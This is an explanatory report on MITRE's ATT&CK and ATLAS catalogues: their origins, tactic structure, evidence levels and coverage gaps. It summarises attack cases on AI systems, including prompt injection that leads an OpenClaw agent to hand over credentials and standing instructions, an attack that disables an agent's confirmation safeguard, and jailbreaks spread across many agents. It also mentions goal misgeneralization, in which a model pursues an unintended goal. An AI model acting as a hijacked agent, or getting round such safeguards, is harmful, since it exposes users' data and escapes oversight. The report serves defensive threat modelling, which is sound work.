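# MITRE ATLAS and adversarial threat taxonomies as a frame for AI risk

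## What are MITRE, ATT&CK and ATLAS, and why do they start from an attacker?

MITRE ATLAS is a public catalogue of the ways people attack artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Its publisher, the MITRE Corporation, is an American non-profit that does research and engineering for the US government. MITRE modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, an older catalogue that security teams use to describe how intruders break into computer networks and what they do once inside. Both describe events from the point of view of an adversary, a party that deliberately acts against a system or its owner. But AI systems also fail when nobody is attacking them. Whether a catalogue of attacks can include those failures depends a good deal on why MITRE built it around attackers.

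### MITRE's standing with agencies and companies

MITRE runs federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), which work for US agencies under long-term sponsorship. MITRE's *R&D Centers* web page lists six, with sponsors including the Department of War and the Federal Aviation Administration.

MITRE is trusted partly because of its legal form. Under section *35.017 Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the US government's procurement rulebook, an FFRDC gets more access to government and supplier data than an ordinary contractor, including sensitive and proprietary data. In return it must act in the public interest, stay free of organizational conflicts of interest and disclose its affairs fully to its sponsor. The government also does not intend an FFRDC to use that access to compete with private firms. MITRE goes further, saying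 that by law its centers cannot make products or compete directly with industry. So a security company can share what it knows about an intrusion without helping a competitor, and a software vendor can label its product with MITRE's terms without advertising a competitor's product.

It also helps that ATT&CK is free for any person or organization to use, as *Best Practices for MITRE ATT&CK® Mapping* points out. The guide is published by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US agency for civilian network defence. When it updated the guide, CISA (2023) urged the whole field to adopt ATT&CK as a "common language for threat actor analysis". CISA coordinated the update with a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) that MITRE operates, so the endorsement is not entirely independent.

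Companies also advise MITRE on ATT&CK through a council that MITRE (2026) announced in February 2026. Its members come from Microsoft, Google, JPMorgan Chase and CISA, among others, and MITRE still makes the decisions. In the same announcement, MITRE cited a 2022 survey in which more than 80% of North American organizations called ATT&CK "critical" or "very important" to their security operations. MITRE did not say who ran the survey or how many organizations took part, so the exact figure deserves little weight. Large companies lend staff to the project, which is better evidence that they treat it as a shared reference.

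### How ATT&CK grew out of a detection exercise

In 2010 MITRE set up FMX, a research environment inside a live part of its own corporate network, where staff could test ways of detecting intruders. According to *MITRE ATT&CK®* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018), the paper that sets out the catalogue's design, the researchers assumed that an intruder had already got in. One team imitated a known group of hackers while another hunted for it in the monitoring data, and the main measure of success was "How well are we doing at detecting documented adversary behavior?" Both teams needed the same list of what adversaries do, the attackers to write their scenarios and the defenders to score their progress. MITRE drew up the first version of that list, ATT&CK, in September 2013 and published it in May 2015.

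ATT&CK describes attacks in terms of tactics, techniques, sub-techniques and procedures. A tactic is the adversary's aim at one stage of an attack, such as gaining first access; Strom and colleagues call it the "why". A technique is a way of achieving a tactic, and a sub-technique is a more specific form of it. A procedure is what a particular adversary actually did. In password theft, for example, the tactic is Credential Access. One technique for it is OS Credential Dumping, which means copying login secrets out of the operating system. One sub-technique is copying them from the memory of LSASS, the Windows process that checks logins. A procedure might be APT28, a hacking group that Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence, using the scripting tool PowerShell to inject code into LSASS and scrape the secrets from its memory. This single procedure involves several entries,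 because PowerShell and process injection have their own entries in the catalogue.

Strom and colleagues wanted a middle level of detail. Broad models such as Lockheed Martin's Cyber Kill Chain, which divides an attack into a handful of phases, do not show what an intruder does on a given machine. Databases of software flaws list thousands of individual holes but include little about when anyone would use them. The paper discusses two borderline cases. The team gave process injection, which hides malicious code inside a harmless running program, its own entry because many groups use it and it works differently enough from related methods. They filed SQL injection, which slips database commands through a badly secured web form, as a detail under Exploit Public-Facing Application because it is one variation on breaking in through faulty software.

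The catalogue has grown a great deal since 2015. Version 20, released on October 13, 2026, contains profiles of 182 adversary groups, 971 pieces of software and 61 campaigns, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026).

| Version and domain | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| First public version, May 2015 | 9 | 96 | none |
| Version 20, Enterprise (company networks and cloud) | 15 | 227 | 479 |
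| Version 20, Mobile | 12 | 78 | 47 |
| Version 20, Industrial control systems | 12 | 78 | 26 |

### The case for the adversary's viewpoint

Many security models start from the defender. They name properties to protect, such as confidentiality, or score how severe a vulnerability is. Strom and colleagues objected that these models don't show an analyst what caused an alert or how it relates to other events on the network. An analyst who knows what intruders usually want next can read the same alert as one step in a sequence. Taking the attacker's viewpoint also helps with planning, since a defender can go through an adversary's known moves and check which of them the current defences would catch.

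This is a good argument about detecting intruders in networks where intruders are to be expected. It doesn't establish that the adversary's viewpoint suits every way a system can go wrong, and the paper doesn't claim that it does.

The attacker's viewpoint also determines where an event belongs. In an example from Strom and colleagues, an intruder who deletes files to avoid detection is using a tactic then named Defense Evasion, which MITRE split into Stealth and Defense Impairment in April 2026 (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026). If the intruder deletes files to do damage, the act is Data Destruction, under the tactic Impact. The command could be the same in both cases, and only the aim differs. If an administrator wipes the same files by accident, the scheme has no place for the event, however bad the loss, because no adversary's aim is involved.

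In practice, analysts often cannot see the aim. *Ambiguous Techniques* (Feffer, Cunningham and Sundar, 2025) covers ATT&CK entries whose visible traces don't show whether anyone means harm. One example is System Network Configuration Discovery, since an intruder may look up a machine's network settings, but so may a technician fixing a faulty connection. The paper says that "detection engineers need to infer motive from security logs," and its method is to add context. An analyst can check whether outside intelligence points to attacks on that industry, which other techniques appeared before or after, and who did what on which machine and when. ATT&CK is of little help in inferring motive, because someone has to judge that an adversary is present before its labels mean anything. With human intruders, there is at least a person whose motive an investigation can uncover.

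Strom and colleagues say ATT&CK's content comes "largely" from public reports of incidents, because real cases keep the catalogue focused on threats that defenders are likely to meet and keep out clever ideas that are too difficult or too useless for anyone to try. But ATT&CK doesn't always require a report of real use. The paper distinguishes four grades of evidence: behaviour publicly reported in real use, behaviour reported only privately but using a publicly known technique, behaviour that is probably in use but underreported, and behaviour with no report of use, such as a new method published by red teams (testers who play the attacker). MITRE can admit the last two at its discretion, partly because adversaries have been known to copy published methods. These exceptions are sensible given how little defenders disclose. The paper says victims and investigators never make the vast majority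 of discovered incidents public, so a method's absence from the catalogue is weak evidence that nobody is using it.

The list of aims can also change when adversaries change what they do. The early tactics mostly suited information theft and had no good place for ransomware or disk-wiping malware, so MITRE added the Impact tactic in 2019 to cover attacks of that kind. The paper also considers fields where no adversaries operate, or where nobody has collected data on them, and gives building automation as a possible example. It advises that a catalogue for such a field may have to draw heavily on theoretical attacks and the work of red teams, and that the result would not count as an ATT&CK model.

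### ATLAS

ATLAS, short for Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems, applies the same idea to AI. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, explain that MITRE created it because older cybersecurity models, though still essential, do not fully capture the new routes of attack that AI opens. Like ATT&CK, it is organised into tactics and techniques. MITRE (2023) described its sources as observed attacks and "realistic demonstrations" by AI red teams and security groups. Demonstrations are therefore part of the definition of ATLAS, whereas ATT&CK includes them at discretion. One recorded attack fooled a facial recognition system used by a foreign tax authority, with losses of over $77 million. Companies including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and JPMorganChase have contributed through a joint project since 2024, and MITRE now updates the catalogue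 monthly. ATLAS and ATT&CK overlap, since version 20 of ATT&CK has its own AI-related techniques and an entry for an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems.

### Threats, hazards and AI that fails by itself

An AI model is a program that gets its behaviour from training, which adjusts a very large set of internal numbers until the model's outputs score well on some signal, such as a reward for finishing a task. Deployment is the use of the trained model for real work. Conditions in deployment may differ from those in training, which researchers call distribution shift. An AI agent is a model connected to software that lets it use tools and act over many steps, such as reading mail, running code and paying a bill.

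An adversary can attack at either stage, by slipping corrupt examples into the training data or by using prompt injection after deployment, which means planting text in what a model reads so that it follows the planter's instructions. Agents give attackers more opportunities, because a hijacked agent can act as well as answer. Cunningham and Dotter attribute new opportunities for adversaries to agents' reduced human oversight. Reduced oversight also matters without an adversary, since an agent's own mistakes can turn into actions just as quickly.

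A car's hydraulic brakes illustrate the difference between a threat and a hazard. They depend on fluid pressure in a line between the pedal and the wheels, and that line can be cut by someone with a grudge or eaten through by rust. The person with the grudge is a threat, which is a possible source of deliberate harm, described by who might act and how. A moving car with no pressure in its brake line is a hazard, which is a system state that can lead to harm, whatever caused it. Thinking about the threat leads to locking the garage and looking for tool marks, while thinking about the hazard leads to adding a second brake circuit and a warning light for low fluid, which help whether the line was cut or rusted through.

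The locked garage is still useful with a second circuit, because a saboteur who knows about that circuit can cut both lines, whereas rust is not deliberate. This is a good reason to treat security, which protects a system against adversaries, as its own discipline. Safety is the wider concern of keeping a system from doing harm, whether through sabotage, accidents or wear, so even an excellent catalogue of saboteurs' methods may contain nothing about rust.

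AI systems can also fail without an attacker, and some of these failures look deliberate. In goal misgeneralization, a model that did well in training competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations, even though its training signal was correct and nobody tampered with the data or planted an instruction. An observer could easily describe this behaviour in terms of aims and methods, as ATT&CK and ATLAS describe attacks. It is much less clear that the description would be right or would lead anyone to the correct repair. If it would not, people who use ATLAS as their picture of AI risk need to supplement it or start from something else.

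## How is ATLAS built, and how does an attack get into it?

ATLAS began as an attempt to convince security analysts that attacks on machine learning (ML), the training process behind nearly all current AI, were a serious threat. In a Microsoft survey of 28 organizations, 25 lacked the right tools to secure their ML systems, and security analysts generally considered the risk futuristic. Microsoft therefore built a catalogue with MITRE, and eleven organizations contributed, including IBM, NVIDIA and Bosch, according to Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020). They released it in October 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix.

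### From the threat matrix to ATLAS

Microsoft regarded ML security as a job for information security teams, so the catalogue's designers copied the layout of ATT&CK, which analysts already knew. Microsoft had a separate list of ML failure modes for engineers and policymakers. The designers also wanted the catalogue to contain attacks that had really worked. MITRE quoted Mikel Rodriguez, its director of machine learning research, as warning that people who try to imagine every possible vulnerability will "never get anywhere".

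MITRE's *Adversarial ML Threat Matrix* (draft, September 2020) explains how the new matrix differed from ATT&CK. Its tactics referred to the ML part of a network, so "persistence" meant keeping a foothold in the ML system, not just somewhere in the company's network. The matrix marked techniques specific to ML in orange and those taken directly from ATT&CK in white. It needed both kinds because some attackers used only ordinary hacking, some attacked only the model and some did both.

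One of the first case studies shows why they wanted whole sequences rather than a list of weaknesses. Researchers noticed that the security company Proofpoint's email filter left its scores in message headers. They sent many emails through the filter, trained a copy of its model on the scores, and searched the copy for words that raised or lowered a score. They then used those words to write malicious emails that got past the real filter. They copied the model only to get past the filter, which matches Microsoft's experience that attackers steal a model to find ways of fooling it.

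In spring 2021, Palo Alto Networks, McAfee and several others joined the project for version 2.0. Eidson's *MITRE ATLAS Takes on AI System Theft* reports that MITRE renamed it ATLAS because the team thought a stronger name would help more people adopt it. The ATLAS website opened that June.

Additions since then have followed developments in the AI industry. By November 2023, MITRE (2023) was adding attacks on large language models, the models behind chatbots. It had also released draft mitigations, which are security practices or kinds of technology that can stop a technique from working. The 2020 draft had held off on prescribing defences. In September 2025, MITRE added a group of techniques against AI agents, developed with the security company Zenity. They include planting false memories in an agent, changing its configuration and stealing passwords stored in that configuration. Secure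 AI, MITRE's joint project with companies, helped to develop or expand much of the recent material. Cunningham and Dotter credit it with more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, more than 10 mitigations and more than 20 case studies.

The totals below come from MITRE's own release notes, MITRE's *June 2021* (2021), MITRE's *October 2021* (2021) and the notes for September 2025.

| Release | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Mitigations | Case studies |
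|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 16 | 30 | 17 | none listed | 13 |
| October 2021 | 16 | 30 | 17 | none listed | 15 |
| September 2025 | 15 | 66 | 46 | 26 | 33 |

The July 2026 release has 16 tactics. Its case studies are numbered 0 to 67, so there are 68 if MITRE has withdrawn none, about twice as many as ten months earlier.

### The data file

MITRE publishes the whole catalogue as one structured text file that other programs can read. The July 2026 release, MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), contains the tactics, techniques, mitigations and case studies, and the links between them. Each technique has a number, a description, a maturity level and one or more platforms. If ATT&CK has a matching technique, the entry also includes a reference to it.

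The platforms are Predictive AI (such as a spam filter that scores messages), Generative AI (which produces text or images), Agentic AI and Enterprise. Enterprise seems to cover steps that concern the organization around a model. For example, searching for a company's published research has the Enterprise label, while acquiring public datasets has the three AI labels.

The tactics appear below in the rough order of an attack. The dates are those on which MITRE created the current entries.

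| Tactic | What the adversary is doing | Entry created |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Gathering information about the AI system | January 2022 |
| Resource Development | Building, buying or stealing what the attack needs | January 2022 |
| Initial Access | Getting into the AI system | January 2022 |
| AI Model Access | Getting some way to use or inspect the model | May 2021 |
| Execution | Running malicious code through AI files or software | January 2022 |
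| Persistence | Keeping a foothold | January 2022 |
| Privilege Escalation | Getting higher permissions | October 2023 |
| Defense Evasion | Avoiding detection by AI-based security software | January 2022 |
| Credential Access | Stealing account names and passwords | October 2023 |
| Discovery | Learning how the AI environment is laid out | January 2022 |
| Lateral Movement | Moving through that environment | October 2025 |
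| Collection | Gathering AI files and related information | January 2022 |
| AI Attack Staging | Tailoring the attack to the target | May 2021 |
| Command and Control | Communicating with compromised AI systems | April 2024 |
| Exfiltration | Getting stolen data out | January 2022 |
| Impact | Manipulating, disrupting or destroying systems and data | January 2022 |

All sixteen tactic definitions begin with "The adversary is", and fourteen continue with "trying to". Those fourteen include Impact, the tactic for damage, so ATLAS, like ATT&CK, doesn't cover accidental damage.

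Fourteen of the tactics have counterparts in ATT&CK, and MITRE took all fourteen directly from it for the 2021 launch. The creation dates suggest that MITRE later dropped four of them and restored them one or two at a time, as attacks on AI that used them appeared. That would explain why ATLAS had 15 tactics in September 2025, a month before Lateral Movement returned. In the new definition of Lateral Movement, MITRE mentions AI agents as valuable targets because they often have more permissions than ordinary user accounts.

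AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging have no counterpart. A network intruder usually has to break in before doing harm, but an attacker can often reach a model by using the product like any other customer. The Proofpoint researchers did this when they sent emails through the filter. MITRE also counts access to the physical place where a model's data comes from, such as the scene in front of a camera, as model access. AI Attack Staging covers preparation such as training a copy of the target model or crafting inputs to fool it. Some of this happens on the attacker's own computers, where the defender cannot see it or easily prevent it.

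The two catalogues have also begun to diverge. MITRE split Defense Evasion into two tactics in ATT&CK but kept it as one in ATLAS, where it still appears in the July file. The ATLAS definition is about hiding from AI-based security software, but MITRE applies the tactic more broadly. In one case study, an attack switches off the setting that makes an agent ask its user before running dangerous commands. MITRE put this step under Defense Evasion, although it disables a safeguard rather than hiding anything.

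A case study is a chain of steps, each with one technique and one tactic. As in ATT&CK, the tactic is the attacker's aim, so the same technique can serve different tactics. MITRE lists the technique Evade AI Model, for example, under a different tactic in each of three case studies. The tactic is Initial Access in the fraud against a foreign tax authority, where criminals fooled a facial recognition system to pass as somebody else. It is Defense Evasion in the case where researchers fooled a spyware detector with altered network traffic, and Impact in the case where another team made translation services produce vulgar or incomplete sentences.

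The chains also vary greatly in length. A case about SesameOp, a piece of espionage malware, has one step, even though the intruders had been in the victim's system for months. They used an OpenAI service as a hidden channel for their commands, and this seems to be the only part MITRE thought belonged in ATLAS. A case about the Russian group APT28 has eight steps, including the ordinary phishing email that started the attack. The malware in that case used a language model to write its commands. In both cases the attackers used AI as a tool rather than targeting it, so ATLAS now covers somewhat more than attacks on AI.

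### What counts as evidence

MITRE's instructions to ATT&CK contributors, *Contribute*, now exclude hypothetical techniques, laboratory proofs of concept and anything that only red teams have done. Strom and colleagues' 2018 design paper still allowed some such entries at MITRE's discretion.

ATLAS has always been more open. An early description, MITRE's *ATLAS*, includes "the state of the possible from academic research" among its sources. Since September 2025 MITRE has dealt with the difference in quality by giving every technique one of three maturity levels:

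- Feasible: the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- Demonstrated: it has worked in a red team exercise, or in a demonstration on a realistic AI-enabled system.
- Realized: a threat actor has used it in a real incident.

These levels describe what people have documented, and they can be misleading as a guide to how difficult or common a technique is. In the July 2026 file, searching preprints (research papers released before peer review) is Demonstrated, while searching journals and conference proceedings is only Feasible, even though attackers can clearly do both. Preprint searching probably has the higher level because the researchers in the first case study found their target through a preprint, which gave that step a documented example.

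From the start, MITRE's *Adversarial ML Threat Matrix* asked contributors to check that a case study met three conditions before submitting it. The attack had to compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an ML system by exploiting a vulnerability. The target had to be a commercial system in production. The contributor had to have published the work or have permission to share it.

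MITRE has never applied the second condition very strictly. One of the original case studies is about GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI was releasing in stages because it considered the full version dangerous. Two researchers rebuilt the model from public documentation and released their version before OpenAI released the full one. They didn't break into anything or touch a production system, but ATLAS still includes the case and treats them as the adversary. MITRE reasons that a bad actor could have followed the same procedure.

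Anyone can propose an entry. In 2020 people did this by email or by suggesting changes to the public files, and the Secure AI project has since added submission forms for techniques, mitigations and case studies. Companies that would rather not publish an incident can report it to MITRE through a protected channel. Security companies like to advertise their accepted case studies. Trend Micro, which contributed one in 2025 about an attack that poisons a model while a company is building it, pointed out that MITRE had accepted only 31 since 2020.

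Most case studies record demonstrations. MITRE labels each one either Incident or Exercise, and of the 23 that it added between January and July 2026, 19 are exercises. The four incidents are:

- Someone planted destructive instructions in an Amazon coding assistant.
- An unknown person released a tool for AI agents that secretly copied users' emails.
- A group that Microsoft calls Storm-2139 sold ways around the safeguards on Microsoft's AI services.
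- Three Chinese AI companies used about 24,000 accounts to train their own models on the outputs of Anthropic's model Claude.

Incident entries also have a field for the reporter, who is sometimes the victim. In the case of the Chinese companies, Anthropic is both the target and the reporter. The entry has no field to show whether anyone else has confirmed the account, so the check is weaker than the word "Realized" may suggest. It is hard to see how MITRE could do much better, though, since often only the victim has the logs.

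### Monthly releases and rapid response

ATLAS began monthly releases in 2026, while ATT&CK still changes about twice a year. A release doesn't always add case studies. The creation dates in the July file show three new ones in January, four in February, five in March, none in April or May, six in June and five in July.

Some of these cases were more than a year old when ATLAS added them. The security company HiddenLayer showed in October 2024 that instructions hidden in a PDF could make Claude delete a user's files, and the case entered ATLAS in January 2026. The Storm-2139 case took about a year and a half to enter.

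MITRE's other change in 2026, the rapid response report, is meant to shorten this delay. The first one was about OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that people run on their own computers and talk to through chat apps. It can read files, run commands and send messages, and users can extend it with add-ons called skills. Between January 25 and February 3, 2026, researchers published four ways to attack it. All four were in ATLAS by February 6, and MITRE (2026) published its report three days later.

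The report combines the four cases into one graph of attack paths. Sundar (2026) explains in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* that the aim was to find "chokepoint" techniques, which adversaries rely on. A defender who blocks a technique shared by several attacks stops them all. The common techniques included prompt injection, getting the agent to use its tools, and changing its configuration.

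This is a sensible way to plan defences, but the evidence does not show which techniques are most likely in practice. There are only four cases, and two of them are by the same person. The report calls them incidents, but the data file lists all four as exercises. They show what researchers tried during ten days when OpenClaw was new and interesting, and criminals may prefer other techniques. In 2020 MITRE warned users that the matrix was "not a risk prioritization framework". The 2026 report still uses ATLAS to prioritize risks, using an attack's maturity to estimate how likely it is.

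There are also some signs of haste. MITRE says it found seven new techniques unique to OpenClaw, but its table lists fourteen without showing which seven are new, and at least five of the fourteen had been in ATLAS since September 2025. For three of them, the mitigations column has only a note that MITRE is still investigating.

The report also describes an attack in which a researcher published a skill with hidden malicious instructions, and says it had more than 4,000 downloads within an hour. But according to the case study in the July file, the researcher ran a script to inflate the download count, and 16 people downloaded and ran the skill in the first eight hours. Getting 16 people to run a stranger's code is still a real result, though a much smaller one than the download count suggests, and the fake popularity was part of what the researcher wanted to expose.

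Still, a description published within days is useful even if it needs correcting, and monthly releases make corrections easy. MITRE revised the poisoned-skill entry in July.

The structured format has other uses. The Secure AI project has written playbooks that companies can use to stage attacks on their own systems, beginning with prompt injection against an internal chatbot. MITRE has also published the code for an AI agent that answers questions about ATLAS.

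### One entry, field by field

The first of the four OpenClaw cases, AML.CS0048, is about users who left their control interfaces, the web pages where they manage their agents, open to the internet. The entry uses OpenClaw's earlier name, ClawdBot. It is classified as an Exercise, dated January 25, 2026, and lists the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly as the actor. It cites the software's public code page, a page of search results and O'Reilly's own post on X. The account of what happened therefore relies on the person who did it, which is normal for an exercise.

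After a summary come ten steps, in this order:

| Step | Tactic | Technique | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reconnaissance | Search Open Technical Databases | O'Reilly found hundreds of exposed interfaces |
| 2 | Initial Access | Exploit Public-Facing Application | A configuration mistake let him past the login |
| 3 | Credential Access | Credentials from AI Agent Configuration | He read stored keys for other services |
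| 4 | Execution | LLM Prompt Injection | He gave the agent instructions |
| 5 | Discovery | Discover LLM System Information | The agent showed him its standing instructions |
| 6 | Credential Access | AI Agent Tool Credential Harvesting | The agent gave him more secrets |
| 7 | Privilege Escalation | AI Agent Tool Invocation | He got full control of the agent's container |
| 8 | Defense Evasion | Manipulate User LLM Chat History | He could have altered the chat history |
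| 9 | Exfiltration | Exfiltration via Cyber Means | He could have copied private conversations |
| 10 | Impact | External Harms | He could have sent messages as the user |

A container is a sealed-off compartment in which software runs, so controlling it gives an attacker less than controlling the whole computer. The sequence still shows what is special about attacking an agent. After the second step, O'Reilly needed little conventional hacking because the agent already had the keys and the tools. From the fourth step to the seventh, he mostly just asked the agent to use them. A list of software flaws would include the mistake in step 2 but would not show most of what made it serious.

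Some of the labels fit loosely. O'Reilly used Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, and this step is labeled Search Open Technical Databases. The name fits well enough, but MITRE describes the technique as looking through research papers, preprints and technical blogs to learn how an organization uses AI.

The label on step 4 looks like a mistake. ATLAS distinguishes direct prompt injection, in which the attacker types instructions to the model, from indirect prompt injection, in which the model reads them in other content, such as a web page. According to the description, O'Reilly prompted the agent directly, but the technique number is for indirect injection. The error matters a little because the two kinds need different defences, and a filter on incoming web pages would not have stopped him.

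Steps 8 to 10 never happened. Their descriptions list what O'Reilly "could have" done with his access, but the entry has no field that marks a step as hypothetical. Software that counts techniques and tactics will therefore treat these three steps like the seven he carried out.

The same problem affects incidents. In the entry on the Amazon coding assistant, the summary quotes Amazon as saying the planted code failed to run because of a syntax error. Yet the entry's last step describes the prompt making the assistant delete files and cloud resources, as if the attack had worked. Both entries follow an attack to the goal an adversary would have had, whether or not anyone reached it. This helps defenders anticipate what comes next, but it makes the entries a poor basis for counting harm.

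The label Exercise also needs care, because the choice between Exercise and Incident seems to depend on who acted and why, and hardly at all on what happened to anyone's system. MITRE lists O'Reilly's case as an Exercise. O'Reilly was a researcher giving a warning, but found keys and tokens on a number of live installations, apparently other people's, and had full control of the container in at least one. MITRE lists Skynet, a half-finished piece of malware with a prompt injection meant to fool AI-based malware detectors, as an Incident, and took its unknown author to be a threat actor. The security company Check Point, which found Skynet, tested the injection on several models, and it did not work on any of them.

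## How much of the attack landscape does ATLAS cover?

MITRE built ATLAS to describe deliberate attacks on AI systems, so that purpose is a fair first test of its coverage. Three research teams compared ATLAS with other threat lists in 2025 and 2026, and all found gaps. How much a gap matters depends partly on what people use ATLAS for.

### What security teams do with it

One use of ATLAS is threat modelling, which means working out in advance who might attack a system and how. Suppose a hospital wants an AI agent to read referral letters and book appointments. Its security team can pick out the ATLAS techniques that apply. For example, anyone able to send the hospital a letter could try a prompt injection, and a hijacked agent could misuse the booking system or reveal the passwords in its configuration. The team can then look up the mitigations for each technique.

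Red teams use ATLAS to plan their tests and report the results. The Secure AI project wrote its playbooks for attack emulation, in which a team replays an attacker's known steps to see which ones the defences catch. According to Cunningham and Dotter, the project's code lets a company choose which AI model to run a scenario with. MITRE also plans to connect the code to Caldera, its software for running mock attacks.

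Common labels also help companies exchange incident reports. Two victims who each describe an attack in their own words may not notice that the same method worked on both. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from the Japan AI Safety Institute, describes the link between techniques and documented cases as a key benefit of ATLAS.

Leaving a technique out of ATLAS does little harm to incident sharing, because a company can describe the attack in plain words and propose a new entry. The omission is more serious in threat modelling, where a team that works only from the list may never think of the attack.

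### Attacks that ATLAS lacks

Kiribuchi and colleagues sorted known attacks on AI into eleven types according to how they work, then looked for matching entries in ATLAS.

| Type of attack | Matching ATLAS entries in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 1 |
| Gathering information about training data | Matches for 4 of 6 sub-types |
| Model poisoning | 4 |
| Data poisoning | 5 |
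| Evasion (altering an input so that the model misjudges it) | 3 |
| Energy-latency (inputs that waste computing power) | 2 |
| Prompt stealing | None |
| Prompt injection | 4 |
| Code injection | 2 |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | None |
| Rowhammer | None |

Prompt stealing means working out a prompt from the output it produced, such as an image. Adversarial fine-tuning means giving a model a little extra training that weakens its safeguards. Rowhammer is a hardware attack that reads parts of a memory chip so rapidly that neighbouring bits flip, which can damage a model stored there. The two missing sub-types are attribute inference, which uncovers a private fact about a person in the training data, and property inference, which uncovers a fact about the data as a whole, such as the share of patients with a disease.

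Adversarial fine-tuning is probably the most important of these gaps, since anyone who downloads a model can try it. Kiribuchi and colleagues found that it was also missing from the attack taxonomy of NIST, the US standards agency. ATLAS has grown a lot since the guide came out in 2025, but much of the growth has been about agents, so it may not have closed these gaps.

Still, ATLAS covered at least part of eight of the eleven types, often in finer detail than the guide. It also includes steps around an attack, such as researching the target, that fall outside the eleven types. Counting matches gives only a rough idea of coverage because the two lists divide attacks differently.

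The same problem is worse in a study from Polytechnique Montréal. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) collects 93 threats: 26 from real-world incidents in ATLAS, 12 from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, and 55 from peer-reviewed papers. ATLAS supplied 28% of the total, but that share doesn't measure its coverage because it depends on how many papers the team read. They used an AI system built on ChatGPT to go through more than 300. If they had read 600, the share would probably have been lower without any change in ATLAS.

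Foundjem and colleagues report that ATLAS lacks several threats, including theft of commercial language models through their public interfaces and leakage of memorized training data. But the guide that Kiribuchi and colleagues published the same year matches ATLAS entries to both model extraction and data leakage. The most likely explanation is that ATLAS had the general techniques but lacked these particular versions. Since then, ATLAS has added the case of the three Chinese companies that trained models on Claude's outputs, which is at least close to model theft.

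Another of their missing threats does look new. In preference-guided optimization, an attacker has the target model compare candidate inputs, keeps the one the model chooses and repeats the process until an attack works. The attacker only needs to be able to send text, and larger, better-calibrated models can be more vulnerable because their comparisons are more useful. ATLAS could treat this as one more way of crafting a malicious input or give it its own entry, which makes most sense if the method needs a separate defence. MITRE faced the same choice with SQL injection in ATT&CK.

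Foundjem and colleagues misclassify GPT-2, a language model, as a convolutional neural network, a design used mainly for images. Mistakes like this are a reason to check any gap the study reports against the catalogue before relying on it.

### Threats that nobody has tried yet

Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026), in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, went much further beyond documented attacks. They studied systems in which several AI agents share memory, tools and tasks. They gave a generative AI model an 86-chapter description of how companies build such systems and asked it for threats that would not arise with a single model. It produced about 1,700. A specialist with an NVIDIA certification in agentic AI reviewed them, and the team ended up with 193 main threats in nine categories. They scored sixteen security frameworks against each threat on a three-point scale.

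The highest overall score, 65.3%, went to the Agentic Security Initiative of OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software weaknesses, so ATLAS scored lower. Nguyen and colleagues also found that no framework covered a majority of any single category, which is hard to reconcile with an overall score of 65.3%. The percentage is probably the average score on a scale of one to three, divided by three. A framework that addressed none of the threats would then still get 33%, and the OWASP project's average would be just below the team's expected minimum of two. The sixteen frameworks scored lowest on Non-Determinism, which concerns agents that respond differently to the same input, with an average of 1.231.

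Some of the threats are plausible enough that a defender would want to know about them. In one, an attacker spreads 100 jailbreak attempts (prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards) over 45 agents. Each agent receives about two, which is too few to set off its alarm, and nobody tracks the total. It is reasonable for ATLAS to omit an attack like this until someone has at least demonstrated it, but a company designing a multi-agent system now needs to consider it before then.

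Other items on the list have no attacker. In one, a company cannot explain why its hiring agents favour men, because the agents keep their records in incompatible formats. This endangers job applicants and the company, but ATLAS has no reason to include it. A low score in this study therefore partly reflects threats that are still speculative and problems that aren't attacks. The list is also weakly supported, since it began with 1,700 machine-written candidates and had only one reviewer.

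The three studies suggest that ATLAS covered most of the broad types of attack known in 2025 but lacked many specific versions. Its coverage of threats that arise between agents is probably weaker, as it was for every framework that Nguyen and colleagues tested. None of the studies supports a single percentage for how much of the attack landscape ATLAS covers, because nobody has a complete list of attacks.

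MITRE deliberately waits for evidence of attacks, which limits what ATLAS covers. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025), which proposes Cisco's own broader framework, criticizes ATLAS for relying on documented attacks instead of looking ahead. It also lists gaps in ATLAS's coverage of content safety, attacks that combine text with images or sound, and coordination among agents.

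ATLAS can assign a technique the maturity level Feasible after it has worked only in a laboratory, so its coverage extends somewhat beyond attacks seen in real incidents. Monthly releases and rapid response reports also shorten the time it takes to add an attack. They don't help with attacks that victims kept secret or never noticed, and MITRE's protected reporting channel helps with the secret ones only if victims choose to use it.

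Cisco's report also faults ATLAS for prescribing no controls or governance practices. That is a little harsh, because ATLAS does list mitigations, but the list doesn't specify which ones a company must adopt or who should be responsible for them.

### How often, how bad, and does the defence work?

ATLAS doesn't record how often attackers use a technique or how much damage it does. A technique that one attacker tried once can have the same Realized label as one that criminals use every day. Case study summaries sometimes mention losses, as in the tax fraud, but these mentions aren't a basis for ranking techniques by severity.

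MITRE's answer is again the maturity level. Cunningham and Dotter describe a new filter on the ATLAS website that lets users sort techniques by maturity, which they say helps prioritize emerging and mature threats. The filter helps a small team set aside attacks seen only in laboratories, but most teams will then have to choose between Realized techniques, and the filter doesn't help with that choice.

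Other researchers have tried to get frequencies from ATT&CK. *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats* (2026) ranks 333 ATT&CK techniques for hospitals, partly by how many "entities" use each one. Techniques used by at least ten entities go in the top tier. Six entities are enough if ATT&CK lists no more than two data sources for detecting the technique, since a common technique that is hard to detect deserves early attention. Techniques linked to a software flaw exploited by ransomware groups also go in the top tier.

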